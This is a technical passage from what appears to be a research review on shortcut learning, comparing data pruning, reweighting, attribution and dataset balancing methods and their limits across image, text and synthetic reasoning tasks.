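The paper does not specify whether those runs also restarted the learning rate. If they did, the restart alone cannot have repaired the pretrained model. A change in the balance of the data cannot have repaired it either, because nearly all the second-phase examples in those runs already had non-English targets. The evidence is weaker for models trained from scratch, whose off-target ratio fell more gradually. A run that dropped a random half of the data would help there, and so would one that dropped the translations out of English instead.

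Even so few examples could preserve the shortcut, because cross-entropy gives the largest gradients to examples the model gets wrong. Each step covers roughly 2,200 sentences, and about two of them would have English as the target. If the model began to write other languages for French input, its loss on those two sentences would rise, and the resulting gradients would push it back toward English. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that a strongly learned shortcut takes only a few examples to recall. Their result means that developers can't just phase these examples out gradually.

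Longer second phases reduced wrong-language output further, but 30,000 steps slightly lowered quality on the trained directions. When asked to translate one French sentence about metals into Chinese, the model trained from scratch had switched to Chinese by step 4,000 of the second phase. The pretrained model was still writing mostly English at step 8,000 and produced Chinese only at step 10,000.

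### A hundred hard examples

Translation data comes with language labels, which developers can use to find the harmful examples. Most datasets have no labels showing which examples contain a shortcut, and the shortcut itself may be unknown. Removing every example that contains it could also waste a lot of data if only a few of those examples teach the model to use it.

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested whether some examples teach a shortcut more than others. They first trained a network on small photographs for ten passes through the data and scored each example by

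‖p − y‖₂,

where p is the network's list of class probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With three classes, an example scores 0.37 if the network gives the correct class 0.7 and the others 0.2 and 0.1. It scores 1.21 if the correct class gets only 0.1 and a wrong one gets 0.8. The photographs had no strong shortcut at this stage, so a high score meant that the intended feature was hard to learn.

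In one experiment, researchers drew a line through 100 training images of one class and trained a new network. At test time, they drew the same line through every image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first. When the line had been in the 100 easiest training images, the network misclassified almost none. It had learned the line early in training but later stopped relying on it. When the line had been in the 100 hardest images, the network misclassified nearly all, although those images made up only 0.2% of the training set.

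They repeated the experiment on text. They removed all MNLI pairs with negation words, which left 191,504 training pairs, and added the word "never" to the end of 100 pairs labelled "contradiction". They also added it to test pairs with the other two labels and measured worst-group accuracy.

| Training pairs given "never" | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42 |
| The 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22 |
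| The 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04 |

The gradient formula may explain why difficulty matters so much. An example that the intended feature already gives a margin of 4 does little to strengthen the shortcut, because its gradient is about 1/28 of the gradient at margin 0. A hundred hard examples could therefore push the model towards the shortcut about as strongly as 2,800 easy ones.

Mulchandani and Kim conclude that easy examples do not contribute to the shortcut. This is too strong for text, because adding "never" to the easiest pairs still lowered the score by 12 points.

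Some of the hard pairs may also have had the wrong label. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) used a model's low confidence to flag suspect examples in SNLI, an older inference dataset. When they checked samples by hand, 76% of the flagged pairs were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the rest. If a pair in the "never" experiment was wrongly labelled "contradiction", the intended rule would predict a different label, and only the word "never" would point to "contradiction". The experiment does not separate such pairs from difficult pairs with correct labels.

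### Pruning the hardest examples

To counter a shortcut without having to identify it, Mulchandani and Kim score the difficulty of each example early in an ordinary training run, delete the same proportion of the hardest examples from each class, and train a new network on the rest. In a test on celebrity photographs, where only men wore glasses in the training data, deleting a small share of the hardest images made the network better at recognising women with glasses. They also deleted images of men with glasses directly. Deleting the hardest 10% of these helped a lot, but deleting the easiest ones did not help, even when 97% were removed.

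The procedure works only if the shortcut is weak enough that it hardly affects the difficulty scores. The examples containing it are then spread evenly from easy to hard, and deleting the hardest examples removes the most harmful ones. A strong shortcut makes the examples that contain it look easy, so the hardest examples are mostly those that conflict with it, which the model needs most.

In MNLI, negation words are a strong shortcut for "contradiction". Nearly half of the pairs with the shortcut are in the easiest quarter of the data, and only 15% are in the hardest quarter. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used labels marking which pairs contain negation, and deleted the hardest examples only within the groups where the shortcut matches the answer. Worst-group accuracy for BERT rose from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. This good result on text depended on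 knowing the shortcut, and their tests without such knowledge all used images.

### Removing predictable examples

AFLite, an earlier method, removes the examples that are easiest to predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe it as follows:

1. Train a model on a small part of the data, use it to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers, and set the small part aside.
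2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and test it on the other.
3. Score each example by how often the classifiers got it right when it was in the test part. An example tested 40 times and classified correctly 38 times scores 0.95.
4. Delete a batch of the highest-scoring examples and repeat, until too few examples score above a chosen threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

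If a linear classifier can reliably get an example right, the example probably contains an easy cue, so it can be removed without anyone having to name the cue. The filtering is repeated because deleting one batch changes which cues still work in the remaining examples.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000, then trained RoBERTa on the remaining pairs. As a control, they also trained it on a random subset of SNLI of the same size. They tested the models on the conflicting cases in HANS. The table gives accuracy in percent.

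| Training data | Words from the premise | Unbroken stretch of the premise | Complete grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random 182,000 pairs | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| AFLite's 182,000 pairs | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

Training on the random subset gave worse results than training on the full data, so the gain came from which examples AFLite kept. But the model still got most of the conflicting cases wrong for two of the three shortcuts, and the last score had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. On two other collections of difficult inference questions, the model trained on the filtered data scored within three points of the one trained on the full data in every category.

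AFLite also deletes examples that are easy even without a shortcut. With a stricter threshold that left 92,000 training pairs, human accuracy was 77.8% on the filtered test questions, down from 88.1% on the originals. Some shortcuts also survived the filtering. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis, and so couldn't judge whether it followed from the premise, scored 48.5% on the filtered data, down from 72.0% on the original data but above the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

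The benefit was smaller for images. AFLite cut ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to 40% of its size. A network trained on this subset scored 10.4% on a set of unusual photographs, which was better than training on a random 40% (8.5%) but about half the score from the full data (20.6%). Le Bras and colleagues point out that the text models had the advantage of extensive pretraining.

AFLite deletes easy examples and Mulchandani and Kim delete hard ones, but both methods can delete the same example, because an example can be easy only because of its shortcut. For instance, a hypothesis might contain "never" and contradict its premise in a subtle way. AFLite may delete the pair because "never" makes the label predictable, while Mulchandani and Kim may delete it because it is harder than other pairs with negation. Both would remove an example in which the shortcut gives the correct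 label, which is the kind that encourages the model to learn the shortcut.

### Keeping the ambiguous ones

Swayamdipta and colleagues choose examples by how a model's predictions change during training. For each example, they record the probability the model assigns to the correct label after every pass through the data. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of about 0.30. They call examples with high variability ambiguous and train new RoBERTa models on only the most ambiguous third of each text dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent on tests from outside the training distribution.

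| Training set and task | All data | Random third | Most ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (filling a blank with the right noun) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 87.6 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer the question?) | 81.7 | 78.3 | 83.9 |
| SNLI (inference) | 61.8 | 60.4 | 63.5 |
| MNLI (inference) | 65.0 | 64.6 | 66.9 |

In every test, models trained on the ambiguous third of the data scored about two points higher than models trained on all of it. On WinoGrande, they also scored one point higher than models trained on a third chosen by AFLite, which scored 86.6%. That gap is somewhat larger than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.6 points for each method), but each score averages only three runs. None of these tests isolates a particular shortcut, so the gains could also come from avoiding redundant or mislabelled examples.

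Models still need some easy examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it scored at chance. Replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples was enough for the model to learn.

### Tracing failures back to examples

Data attribution asks a more direct question, namely how the model's prediction on one test example would change if a given training example were missing. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use a linear approximation. For a test example z and a training subset D, they estimate the model's margin on the correct answer as

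Σ τ(z)ᵢ, summed over every training example i in D.

A negative τ(z)ᵢ means that training example i makes the model worse at z. Estimates of these coefficients come from the gradients of 100 models, each trained on half the data.

They next average the coefficients over each group of validation examples, such as entailed pairs that contain negation. Each training example then gets a score

Aᵢ = Σ_g w_g τ(g)ᵢ,

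where τ(g)ᵢ is the average for group g. The weight w_g is proportional to e^(loss on g), and the weights sum to 1, so groups that the model handles badly count for more. Suppose the losses on two groups are 1.0 and 0.2, which gives weights of about 0.69 and 0.31. A training example that lowers the margin by 0.03 on the first group and raises it by 0.02 on the second has a score of about −0.014. Jain and colleagues delete every example with a negative score and retrain.

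This method needs group labels only for the validation data, and an automatic version needs none. The automatic version finds the main direction in which the coefficients vary across validation examples of the same class, and treats the examples at one end as a separate group. This assumes that if a shortcut makes the model fail on a group, its predictions for that group depend on different training examples than its other predictions do.

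Both versions did well on MNLI, where negation words are again the shortcut:

| Method | Group labels it needs | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 67.2 |
| Deleting examples until all groups are the same size | Training and validation | 67.8 |
| Attribution, automatic | None | 75.0 |
| Attribution | Validation | 76.0 |
| Extra weight on the worst group, no deletion | Training and validation | 77.7 |

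The automatic version is the best evidence on text that removal can work without anyone naming the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim's pruning reached about the same accuracy, but it used group labels for the training data. Deleting examples just to equalise the groups hardly helped, so it matters which examples are deleted. Giving extra weight to the worst group did slightly better than any deletion method, but it requires the most labelling. In the other three tests of attribution, all on photographs, the version with validation labels raised worst-group accuracy by 19 to 44 points. *Better than Balancing*, an earlier paper on the same idea, also found that deleting the examples identified by attribution could efficiently reduce a classifier's bias.

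The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Training 100 models to decide which examples to delete is reasonable for a classifier the size of BERT, but much less so for a large language model.

### Scoring the shortcut and the intended feature separately

An ordinary difficulty score mixes two things, how hard the intended feature is and whether the shortcut gives the right answer. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analysed this problem with the neural tangent kernel. Let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, and let α be the share of agreeing cases. If

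βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ,

then early in training, every agreeing case has an expected margin above zero and every conflicting case has one below zero. Loss at that stage says more about the shortcut than about the intended feature. When 95% of the data are agreeing cases, the shortcut needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature for this to happen.

One method trains two networks. The first gives more weight to the examples it already predicts well, so it mostly learns the shortcut. The second is trained with the first network's log-probabilities added to its outputs. If the first network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the combined prediction is already nearly right, and the second network gets little gradient from that example. If that probability is 0.05, the gradient at the output starts out 19 times as large. The second network therefore learns mostly from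 examples where the shortcut fails.

Each example gets one score from each network, equal to its average loss over training. The method uses this score as an estimate, which takes little compute, of how much a network has to memorise the example, hence the name "memorization-guided". It first keeps examples with high average loss in the shortcut network, since these probably lack the shortcut. It then fills the remaining places with examples that contain the shortcut. If the subset is large, it takes those with the easiest intended features, as Mulchandani and Kim's findings would suggest. If the subset is small, it takes examples of mixed difficulty to preserve variety.

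This approach used 10% of the training data and no group labels. It raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9% on bird photographs and from 56.6% to 83.4% on coloured digits. Training on random subsets of the same size gave 62.2% and 1.8%. Average accuracy on the birds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. The main benchmarks all used images, so it is unclear how well the two networks would separate the shortcut from the intended feature in text, where both may depend on the same words.

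*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested older methods for selecting training data on ten datasets, including MNLI and a set of online comments. Scores based on a model's errors or uncertainty could often identify examples that conflict with the shortcut, as expected from Fazla and Hashemi's analysis, but training on a less biased subset did not reliably make the model more robust.

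### Turning examples down instead of deleting them

Deleting an example also discards whatever it could have taught about the intended rule. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, keep all the examples but reduce the influence of suspicious ones. They assume access to a small validation set in which the shortcut does not determine the answer. For each training example they measure A, the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient on the validation set, and R, the share of its gradient that comes from the answer tokens rather than the reasoning tokens. With their settings, the score and the resulting weight are

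S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5) and w = e^(−3S).

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.6 has a score of 0.5 and keeps about 22% of its normal weight.

The method also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. It halves the part that comes from the answer tokens, and if A is below 0.3, it removes the part that lies along the validation gradient. The removed part would have made the model worse on the validation set when A is negative, but better when A is between 0 and 0.3. Cao and colleagues do not explain why removing it is desirable in the second case.

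The experiment used a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether a is at least 5. The training data followed the shortcut rule in 70% of examples and the intended rule in 30%. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on conflicting cases (%) |
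|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 19.4 |
| Deleting examples the model is over 90% sure of | 74.7 | 54.6 |
| Deleting examples by estimated influence | 76.0 | 47.7 |
| Lower weights only | 75.2 | 40.1 |
| Edited gradients only | 73.5 | 40.5 |
| Both | 92.5 | 87.9 |

Lowering the weights alone did worse on the conflicting cases than either kind of deletion. Down-weighting did better than deletion only when combined with edited gradients, so the results don't show that it is better in general.

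The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The settings used in the main experiment scored 87.9% on the conflicting cases there, but only 74.2% in the paper's search over settings. Both scores are higher than those of the deletion methods, but both come from a very small model with 2,000 training examples per task. The method also used a validation set in which every example followed the intended rule, which is hard to collect when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

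## When does removing or balancing examples fail?

Generalization training and most pruning methods assume that a model will rely less on a shortcut if fewer training examples support it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) describes a task where the opposite happened. One of the paper's small transformers learned the intended rule in most runs when the shortcut was right on 90% of the training data, but in none when it was right on half.

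### Odd or even

Each input is a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the model has to decide whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to check whether the largest number is odd or even. The list 3, 12, 7, 5, 4 is a conflicting case, because the sum, 31, is odd but the largest number, 12, is even.

Chou and Hoang trained each model 30 times on 16,384 lists, varied the share of agreeing cases, and tested the models on 2,048 conflicting cases. A run succeeded if the model got all 2,048 right at any check during its 15,000 passes through the data. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30.

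| Layers | Attention heads per layer | 50% agreeing | 70% agreeing | 90% agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 23 |

With 90% agreeing cases, nearly all the one-layer models learned the shortcut and kept it for the whole run. The two-layer models also began with the shortcut, but many later learned the conflicting cases while staying nearly perfect on the agreeing ones. This second stage began anywhere from a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes into training.

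The effect also appeared with shortcuts that did not involve the largest number. When the shortcut was the parity of the first number in the list, the two-layer, two-head model again went from 0 successful runs to 23. In another version, the model had to give the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder, which is right a third of the time by chance. The same model succeeded in 28 runs when the shortcut was right in 15% of cases, in none when it was right in 33%, and in 27 when it was right in 50%. Imbalance therefore helped whether the shortcut was right more or less often than chance, as long as the first number carried some information about the answer.

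Developers who delete agreeing cases until the two groups are the same size want the balance shown in the 50% column. However, Chou and Hoang deleted nothing, and their balanced training set was as large as the others. Deleting agreeing cases from the 90% set would have left only about 3,300 lists, so the experiment does not directly test deletion.

### Shortcut saturation

In Chou and Hoang's explanation, the shortcut soon gives confident right answers where it agrees with the real sum, so the gradients from those cases shrink towards zero, an effect they call saturation. The conflicting cases keep large gradients, which lead a model with enough capacity to learn the real sum. In balanced data, the shortcut is right only half the time, so it never saturates. In gradient starvation, the same shrinking gradients instead hinder learning of the intended feature.

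With 90% agreeing data, the gradient on held-out conflicting cases at the end of training was 8.8 times as large as the gradient on held-out agreeing cases in the one-layer, one-head model, and 16.8 times as large in the two-layer, two-head model.

In the one-layer model, the total gradients from the agreeing and conflicting cases were about equal in size and almost opposite in direction. The training data had nine agreeing cases for every conflicting one, so any model that has settled on the shortcut should show a ratio near nine. The one-layer figure therefore does not mean that the conflicting cases outweighed the agreeing ones. In the two-layer model they did, by nearly two to one on average, but most of those runs had already solved the task by then, so the imbalance may have resulted from the change rather than caused it.

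With 90% agreeing data, attention heads in both models learned to attend to larger numbers, and the correlation between a number's size and its attention score peaked at about 0.98. It stayed there in the one-layer, one-head model but fell to 0.68 by the end of training in the two-layer, two-head model. Runs of the larger model that solved the task finished with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in runs that did not. On balanced data, the larger model's correlation never rose above about 0.3 on average, so it had not formed a strong version of the shortcut.

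Switching attention off also had opposite effects in the two kinds of model. In the version with the first-number shortcut, it raised the one-layer model's accuracy on conflicting cases by 42 percentage points, because the shortcut relied on attention. It lowered the two-layer model's accuracy by 28 points, though this varied widely between runs. These tests show what attention does in a trained model but not that saturation caused the change, and Chou and Hoang describe their evidence as correlational.

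Another possible explanation is that the model learns part of the intended rule by learning the shortcut. Both rules depend on which numbers are odd. When the larger model's preference for large numbers was at its peak, its heads already separated odd from even numbers well (a correlation of 0.80 out of a possible 0.87). With balanced data, the correlation was only 0.29. If this explanation is right, imbalance should help less when the shortcut has nothing in common with the intended rule, as with a coloured border around a photograph.

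### How far the parity result extends

Balanced data sometimes worked. When the numbers ranged only from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head model succeeded in all ten runs at every level of agreement, including 50%. This range allows about 161,000 possible lists, and the training set could cover up to 10% of them. In the main task, it covered about 0.5% of 3.2 million. Balance may therefore be harmful only when the intended rule is hard to learn from the available data.

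A second layer did not always help either. When the task was to find the remainder after dividing by 3 and the shortcut used the largest number, the one-layer, one-head model succeeded in 15 of 30 runs with 50% agreeing cases. The best two-layer model on that task succeeded in 8. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal.

Many of the solutions were also unstable. When weight decay was raised from 0.1 to 0.4, the two-layer, two-head model still reached a perfect score on the main task in 21 of 30 runs, but 15 of those runs later fell back to relying almost completely on the shortcut. Some runs with weight decay of 0.1 also got worse after succeeding. Because a run counts as a success if it ever reaches a perfect score, the table overstates how many models would still perform well at the end of training.

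These results all come from very small transformers on artificial tasks. They are good evidence that a 50/50 split is not always best, but they don't let developers predict when a real dataset should stay unbalanced.

### Deleting examples after training

Balancing changes the data before training starts. If the developer finds the harmful examples only afterwards, the easiest remedy is to delete them and keep training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) tested this on images.

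In one study, researchers added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a faint layer of random noise, to a few training images of one class. They counted how often adding the pattern to a test image raised the network's probability for that class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, altering one to three of the 50,000 or 60,000 training images was enough to raise this count significantly. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed.

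Natural cues can have the same effect. In one set of photographs, the researchers removed every training image with a certain setting, such as autumn, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. Putting back ten such images significantly increased wrong predictions of that object in five of nine trials.

To test deletion, they trained networks for 70 passes with 3 to 100 altered images, then removed those images and trained for another 70 passes. The networks still responded to the pattern about as strongly as before. A second method, which estimates how the network would have turned out without the deleted images, did not help either.

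None of the remaining images pairs the pattern with another class, so training on them does little to make the network unlearn it. If a pixel is black in all of them, the gradient on the weights leaving that pixel is exactly zero. Weight decay can still shrink those weights. Yang and colleagues found that weight decay and adding noise to the inputs during training each weakened the association, but neither removed it completely.

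In translation, late deletion worked much better. Every example that generalization training keeps requires the model to use the target-language tag. Late deletion probably works only when the remaining data train the model to use the cue it had not been using.

The learning rate may also explain part of the difference, since generalization training restarts it. In the image experiments, it had fallen to a thousandth of its starting value by the end of the first 70 passes, and the description of the deletion test does not include a restart. If it stayed that low, the network could hardly have changed in the next 70 passes.

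Retraining from scratch avoids the problem, because a network trained without the pattern cannot learn to associate it with a class. But the developer would have to find every harmful example, and very few are enough to do damage. Similarly, in the translation experiments, keeping 0.1% of the translations into English left the pretrained model's shortcut almost intact.

### Can a dataset be free of shortcuts?

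Even a developer who can retrain has to decide which correlations to remove. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue in *Competency Problems* (2021) that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in language understanding. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually positive, but a competent reader would not decide on that word alone, because the review might be sarcastic or say "not amazing". On their view, each word in an ideal dataset with two labels would appear equally often with both.

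They use a simple model to show why real datasets fall short. Suppose a word starts out equally common with both labels, but the person collecting the data rejects a share r of the negative examples that contain it. For every positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the probability that an example with the word is positive is

1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.1, this is about 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring it back to 50%, and it makes the deviation easier to detect. The usual test statistic is

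z = (p − 0.5) / (0.5/√n),

where p is the observed share of positive examples and n is the number of examples containing the word. A share of 52.6% gives a z of about 0.5 with 100 examples, which could easily be chance, and about 5.3 with 10,000, which could not.

A correlation can be statistically clear but too weak to matter, so Gardner and colleagues also tested whether models learn these correlations. They gave one-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI, the older inference dataset. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it and the 50 with the weakest. The model's probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the first group. The difference was about 2 points on a much smaller dataset. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

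Editing examples can also balance a dataset, but only if the edits change the label about half the time. Gardner and colleagues compared two sets of edited examples. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, a typical word in the edited questions appeared with a changed label 43% of the time, and nearly all the detectable correlations disappeared. On film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many correlations as the originals. If the label always changes, any word the editor leaves alone becomes associated with the opposite label.

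Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extend the argument to combinations of words. Take a training set with four reviews:

- "very good" (positive)
- "very bad" (negative)
- "not good" (negative)
- "not bad" (positive)

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set is balanced by word. But a model can memorise that "very good" is positive and then misclassify "not very good". Removing this shortcut would require balancing pairs of words as well.

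Balancing larger and larger combinations of features eventually destroys the task. If the label depends on whether two bits differ, balancing every pair of bits means each pair appears equally often with both labels, so the bits no longer predict the label. The same happens in any text dataset once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing can remove all the shortcuts and keep the task learnable.

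They also doubt that complete balance is desirable, because people rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out. Someone who hears that a friend received a gift will assume the friend is happy unless given a reason not to. A model trained on data in which gifts please people half the time would lose that default. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which developers may want to remove even when the correlation exists in the real world.

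Their alternatives are to add more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, to let models decline to answer, and to use less fine-tuning data. To illustrate the second, they gave RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence does not reveal whether the writer liked the film, but the model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. This is only one example, and they do not test whether letting a model decline to answer would make it rely less on shortcuts.

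### SimpleLogic

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) put numbers on the cost of balancing. Their task, SimpleLogic, gives a model some facts and rules and asks whether a statement follows from them. For example:

- Alice is kind.
- If kind, then brave.
- If brave and tall, then happy.

The model should answer that "Alice is brave" follows and that "Alice is happy" does not, because the second would require her to be tall and nothing establishes that she is. The words have no meaning beyond their role in the problem, and each problem takes at most six reasoning steps. Zhang and colleagues constructed weights by hand that let BERT solve every such problem, so any failure after training comes from what the model learned.

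The rules-first method of generating problems picks random facts and rules, then works out the answers. The labels-first method decides which statements are true, then picks facts and rules to match. Both can produce any problem in the task. The table gives BERT's accuracy (%) on problems with six steps.

| Training data | Rules first | Rules first, balanced | Labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5 | 88.3 | 57.3 |
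| Rules first, balanced | 97.0 | 94.4 | 68.1 |
| Labels first | 69.2 | – | 99.0 |

A model trained on one kind of problem did badly on the other, although both use the same logic. Training on both kinds did not solve this. The model trained on both was only 55.2% accurate on six-step problems generated by a slightly changed version of the labels-first method, which allowed statements to be proved in more ways.

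One of the cues is the number of rules. Adding a rule cannot make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. In the balanced version, the number of rules no longer predicts the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. Balancing this cue alone raised accuracy on six-step labels-first problems by almost 11 points, which is good evidence that the model had been using it.

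Deleting surplus examples would be the simplest way to balance the data, but it would leave only 339 of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, so the model would train on few long problems. To keep the original mix of lengths, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many problems as they needed and selected from those. They estimate that balancing up to 110 rules would take more than 100 times as many.

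The cost rises quickly when several cues point to the same answer. If a share p of the problems in some group have the answer "true", balancing the group without shrinking it takes at least

1/(2(1 − p))

times the original data. For problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and the factor is about 5.5. Among those whose rules also have a certain average length, p is 0.975 and the factor is 20. With a particular number of rules as well, p is 0.991 and the factor is 55.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such cues together is computationally infeasible.

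That conclusion depends partly on how they generate the data. A program designed to generate unprovable problems with many rules would waste far fewer examples than one that produces them only by chance. But someone would still have to know which cues to balance, and the new program could introduce cues of its own, as both of the original methods did.

### Replies to the case against balancing

The argument that balancing can't succeed is strongest if the standard is to remove every correlation. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all correlations between words and labels alike. Counterfactual invariance, a different standard, requires a model's prediction to stay the same when only the spurious feature changes. Replacing an actor's name in a film review should not change the predicted sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "awful" usually should.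 A dataset can meet either standard without meeting the other. Schwartz and Stanovsky note that, on Eisenstein's account, identifying the harmful correlations requires domain knowledge.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a related distinction between features that are irrelevant to the label and features that the label partly depends on. It argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Negation in MNLI is an example. "Not" does not by itself make a hypothesis contradict its premise, but a model that ignored the word would often be wrong. Developers can safely try to make a model ignore an irrelevant cue such as a publisher's name, but the model has to learn to use "not" in context.

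The number of rules in a SimpleLogic problem does not fit this distinction neatly. It does not determine the answer, but changing it means adding or removing a rule, and that may change which conclusions follow.

Partial balancing can still be useful, even if some shortcuts remain. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that it removes some shortcuts and improves generalization, and the SimpleLogic result is an example. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer detectable correlations between words and labels in the "ambiguous" part of SNLI, which Swayamdipta and colleagues had selected, than in a random sample of the same size. The selection method does not test for these correlations.

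### What deletion costs in coverage

Filtering can also remove examples the model needs to learn from. In SNLI, "nobody" appears almost only in contradictions. Gardner and colleagues point out that deleting the examples that make it predictive could remove the word from the data almost entirely. This would prevent the model from using "nobody" as a shortcut, but also from learning what the word means.

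Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, studied how much variety a model needs to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Their results suggest how deleting examples to remove a shortcut might harm a model, although they did not delete examples for that purpose. In SCAN, one of their tasks, the model turns commands such as "walk left and jump twice" into a sequence of actions. In one test, "jump" is rare in training, and the model has to use it in kinds of commands that it has seen only with other verbs.

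A small transformer scored 3.5% on this test. Zhou and colleagues then added copies of the training commands with made-up verbs. These copies contained no new sentence structures and none of the test commands. Doubling the number of verbs and examples raised the score to 77.4%, and a twentyfold increase raised it to 99.7%. They suggest that variety makes it harder to memorise whole commands, so learning how the parts combine becomes easier by comparison. The gains were much smaller on GeoQuery, a set of human-written geography questions. Accuracy there rose from 42.4% to 47.9% with a twentyfold increase, but only to 45.7% with a 200-fold increase.

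Repeating examples did more damage. In one experiment, the model saw only a fifth of the GeoQuery examples at first, and the rest were added back gradually. The total number of training steps stayed the same, but accuracy fell from 42.4% to 24.8%. It fell to 1.7% when the first fifth was chosen to contain only a fifth of the basic words. Deleting much of a dataset while keeping the same number of steps also makes the model repeat the remaining examples. With the twentyfold dataset, starting with a random fifth of the examples lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, so repetition does the most harm when the remaining set is small.

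Which examples to keep depends on the task. On artificial commands, easy examples worked better. Cutting the maximum length of the training commands from 500 to 62 raised accuracy on the "jump" test from 16.7% to 47.3%. For requests written by people, Zhou and colleagues counted an example as hard if its sentence was unlike the others. Models trained on a quarter of each dataset had the following accuracies (%).

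| Dataset | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter | Half from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS (flight queries) | 40.9 | 52.3 | 48.1 |
| SMCalFlow (requests to an assistant) | 37.4 | 46.4 | 43.7 |
| SMCalFlow-CS (new combinations of requests) | 36.7 | 38.4 | 39.4 |

When each dataset was divided into four levels of difficulty, one of the middle levels did best in all three cases. The easiest quarter did worst, probably because it left out too many ways of phrasing a request. A mixture was best only on the test of new combinations, by one point, which is about as large as the variation between runs.

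Filtering by difficulty can therefore discard useful examples, whether they are rare phrasings among the hardest or the plain cases among the easiest from which a model learns how the parts fit together. Zhou and colleagues worked mainly with three-layer transformers trained from scratch. In preliminary tests with the pretrained model T5, word variety and easy examples seemed to matter less, but repeated training on similar examples still caused substantial overfitting.

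## Do large language models still learn shortcuts?

Large language models still learn shortcuts, at least in tests of models released up to mid-2026. The evidence is harder to interpret than it was for BERT on MNLI, because researchers rarely know all of a large language model's training data and so can't count the examples that support or contradict a suspected shortcut. Instead, they can introduce a correlation through fine-tuning, or change a cue in the prompt and check whether the answer changes with it.

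### Sentence patterns and subjects

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately linked the subject area of training sentences to their grammatical pattern, which they describe as a sequence of parts of speech. If training questions about countries usually share the pattern of "Where is Paris located?", a model may learn to answer that pattern with a country. In their illustration, the model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar pattern but no meaning.

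The training set had 21,606 examples built from facts such as the country a city is in or the genre of a work. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. The wording was deliberately vague, for example "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that the meaning gave no hint of the subject. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on these sentences and tested it with five variants of each prompt:

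- **Exact:** the wording used in training.
- **Synonym:** the same pattern, with words of similar meaning.
- **Antonym:** the same pattern, with words that reverse or break the meaning, as in "Where is Paris undefined?"
- **Disfluent:** the same pattern, filled with random words.
- **Paraphrase:** the same meaning in a different pattern, as in "Can you tell me where to find Paris?"

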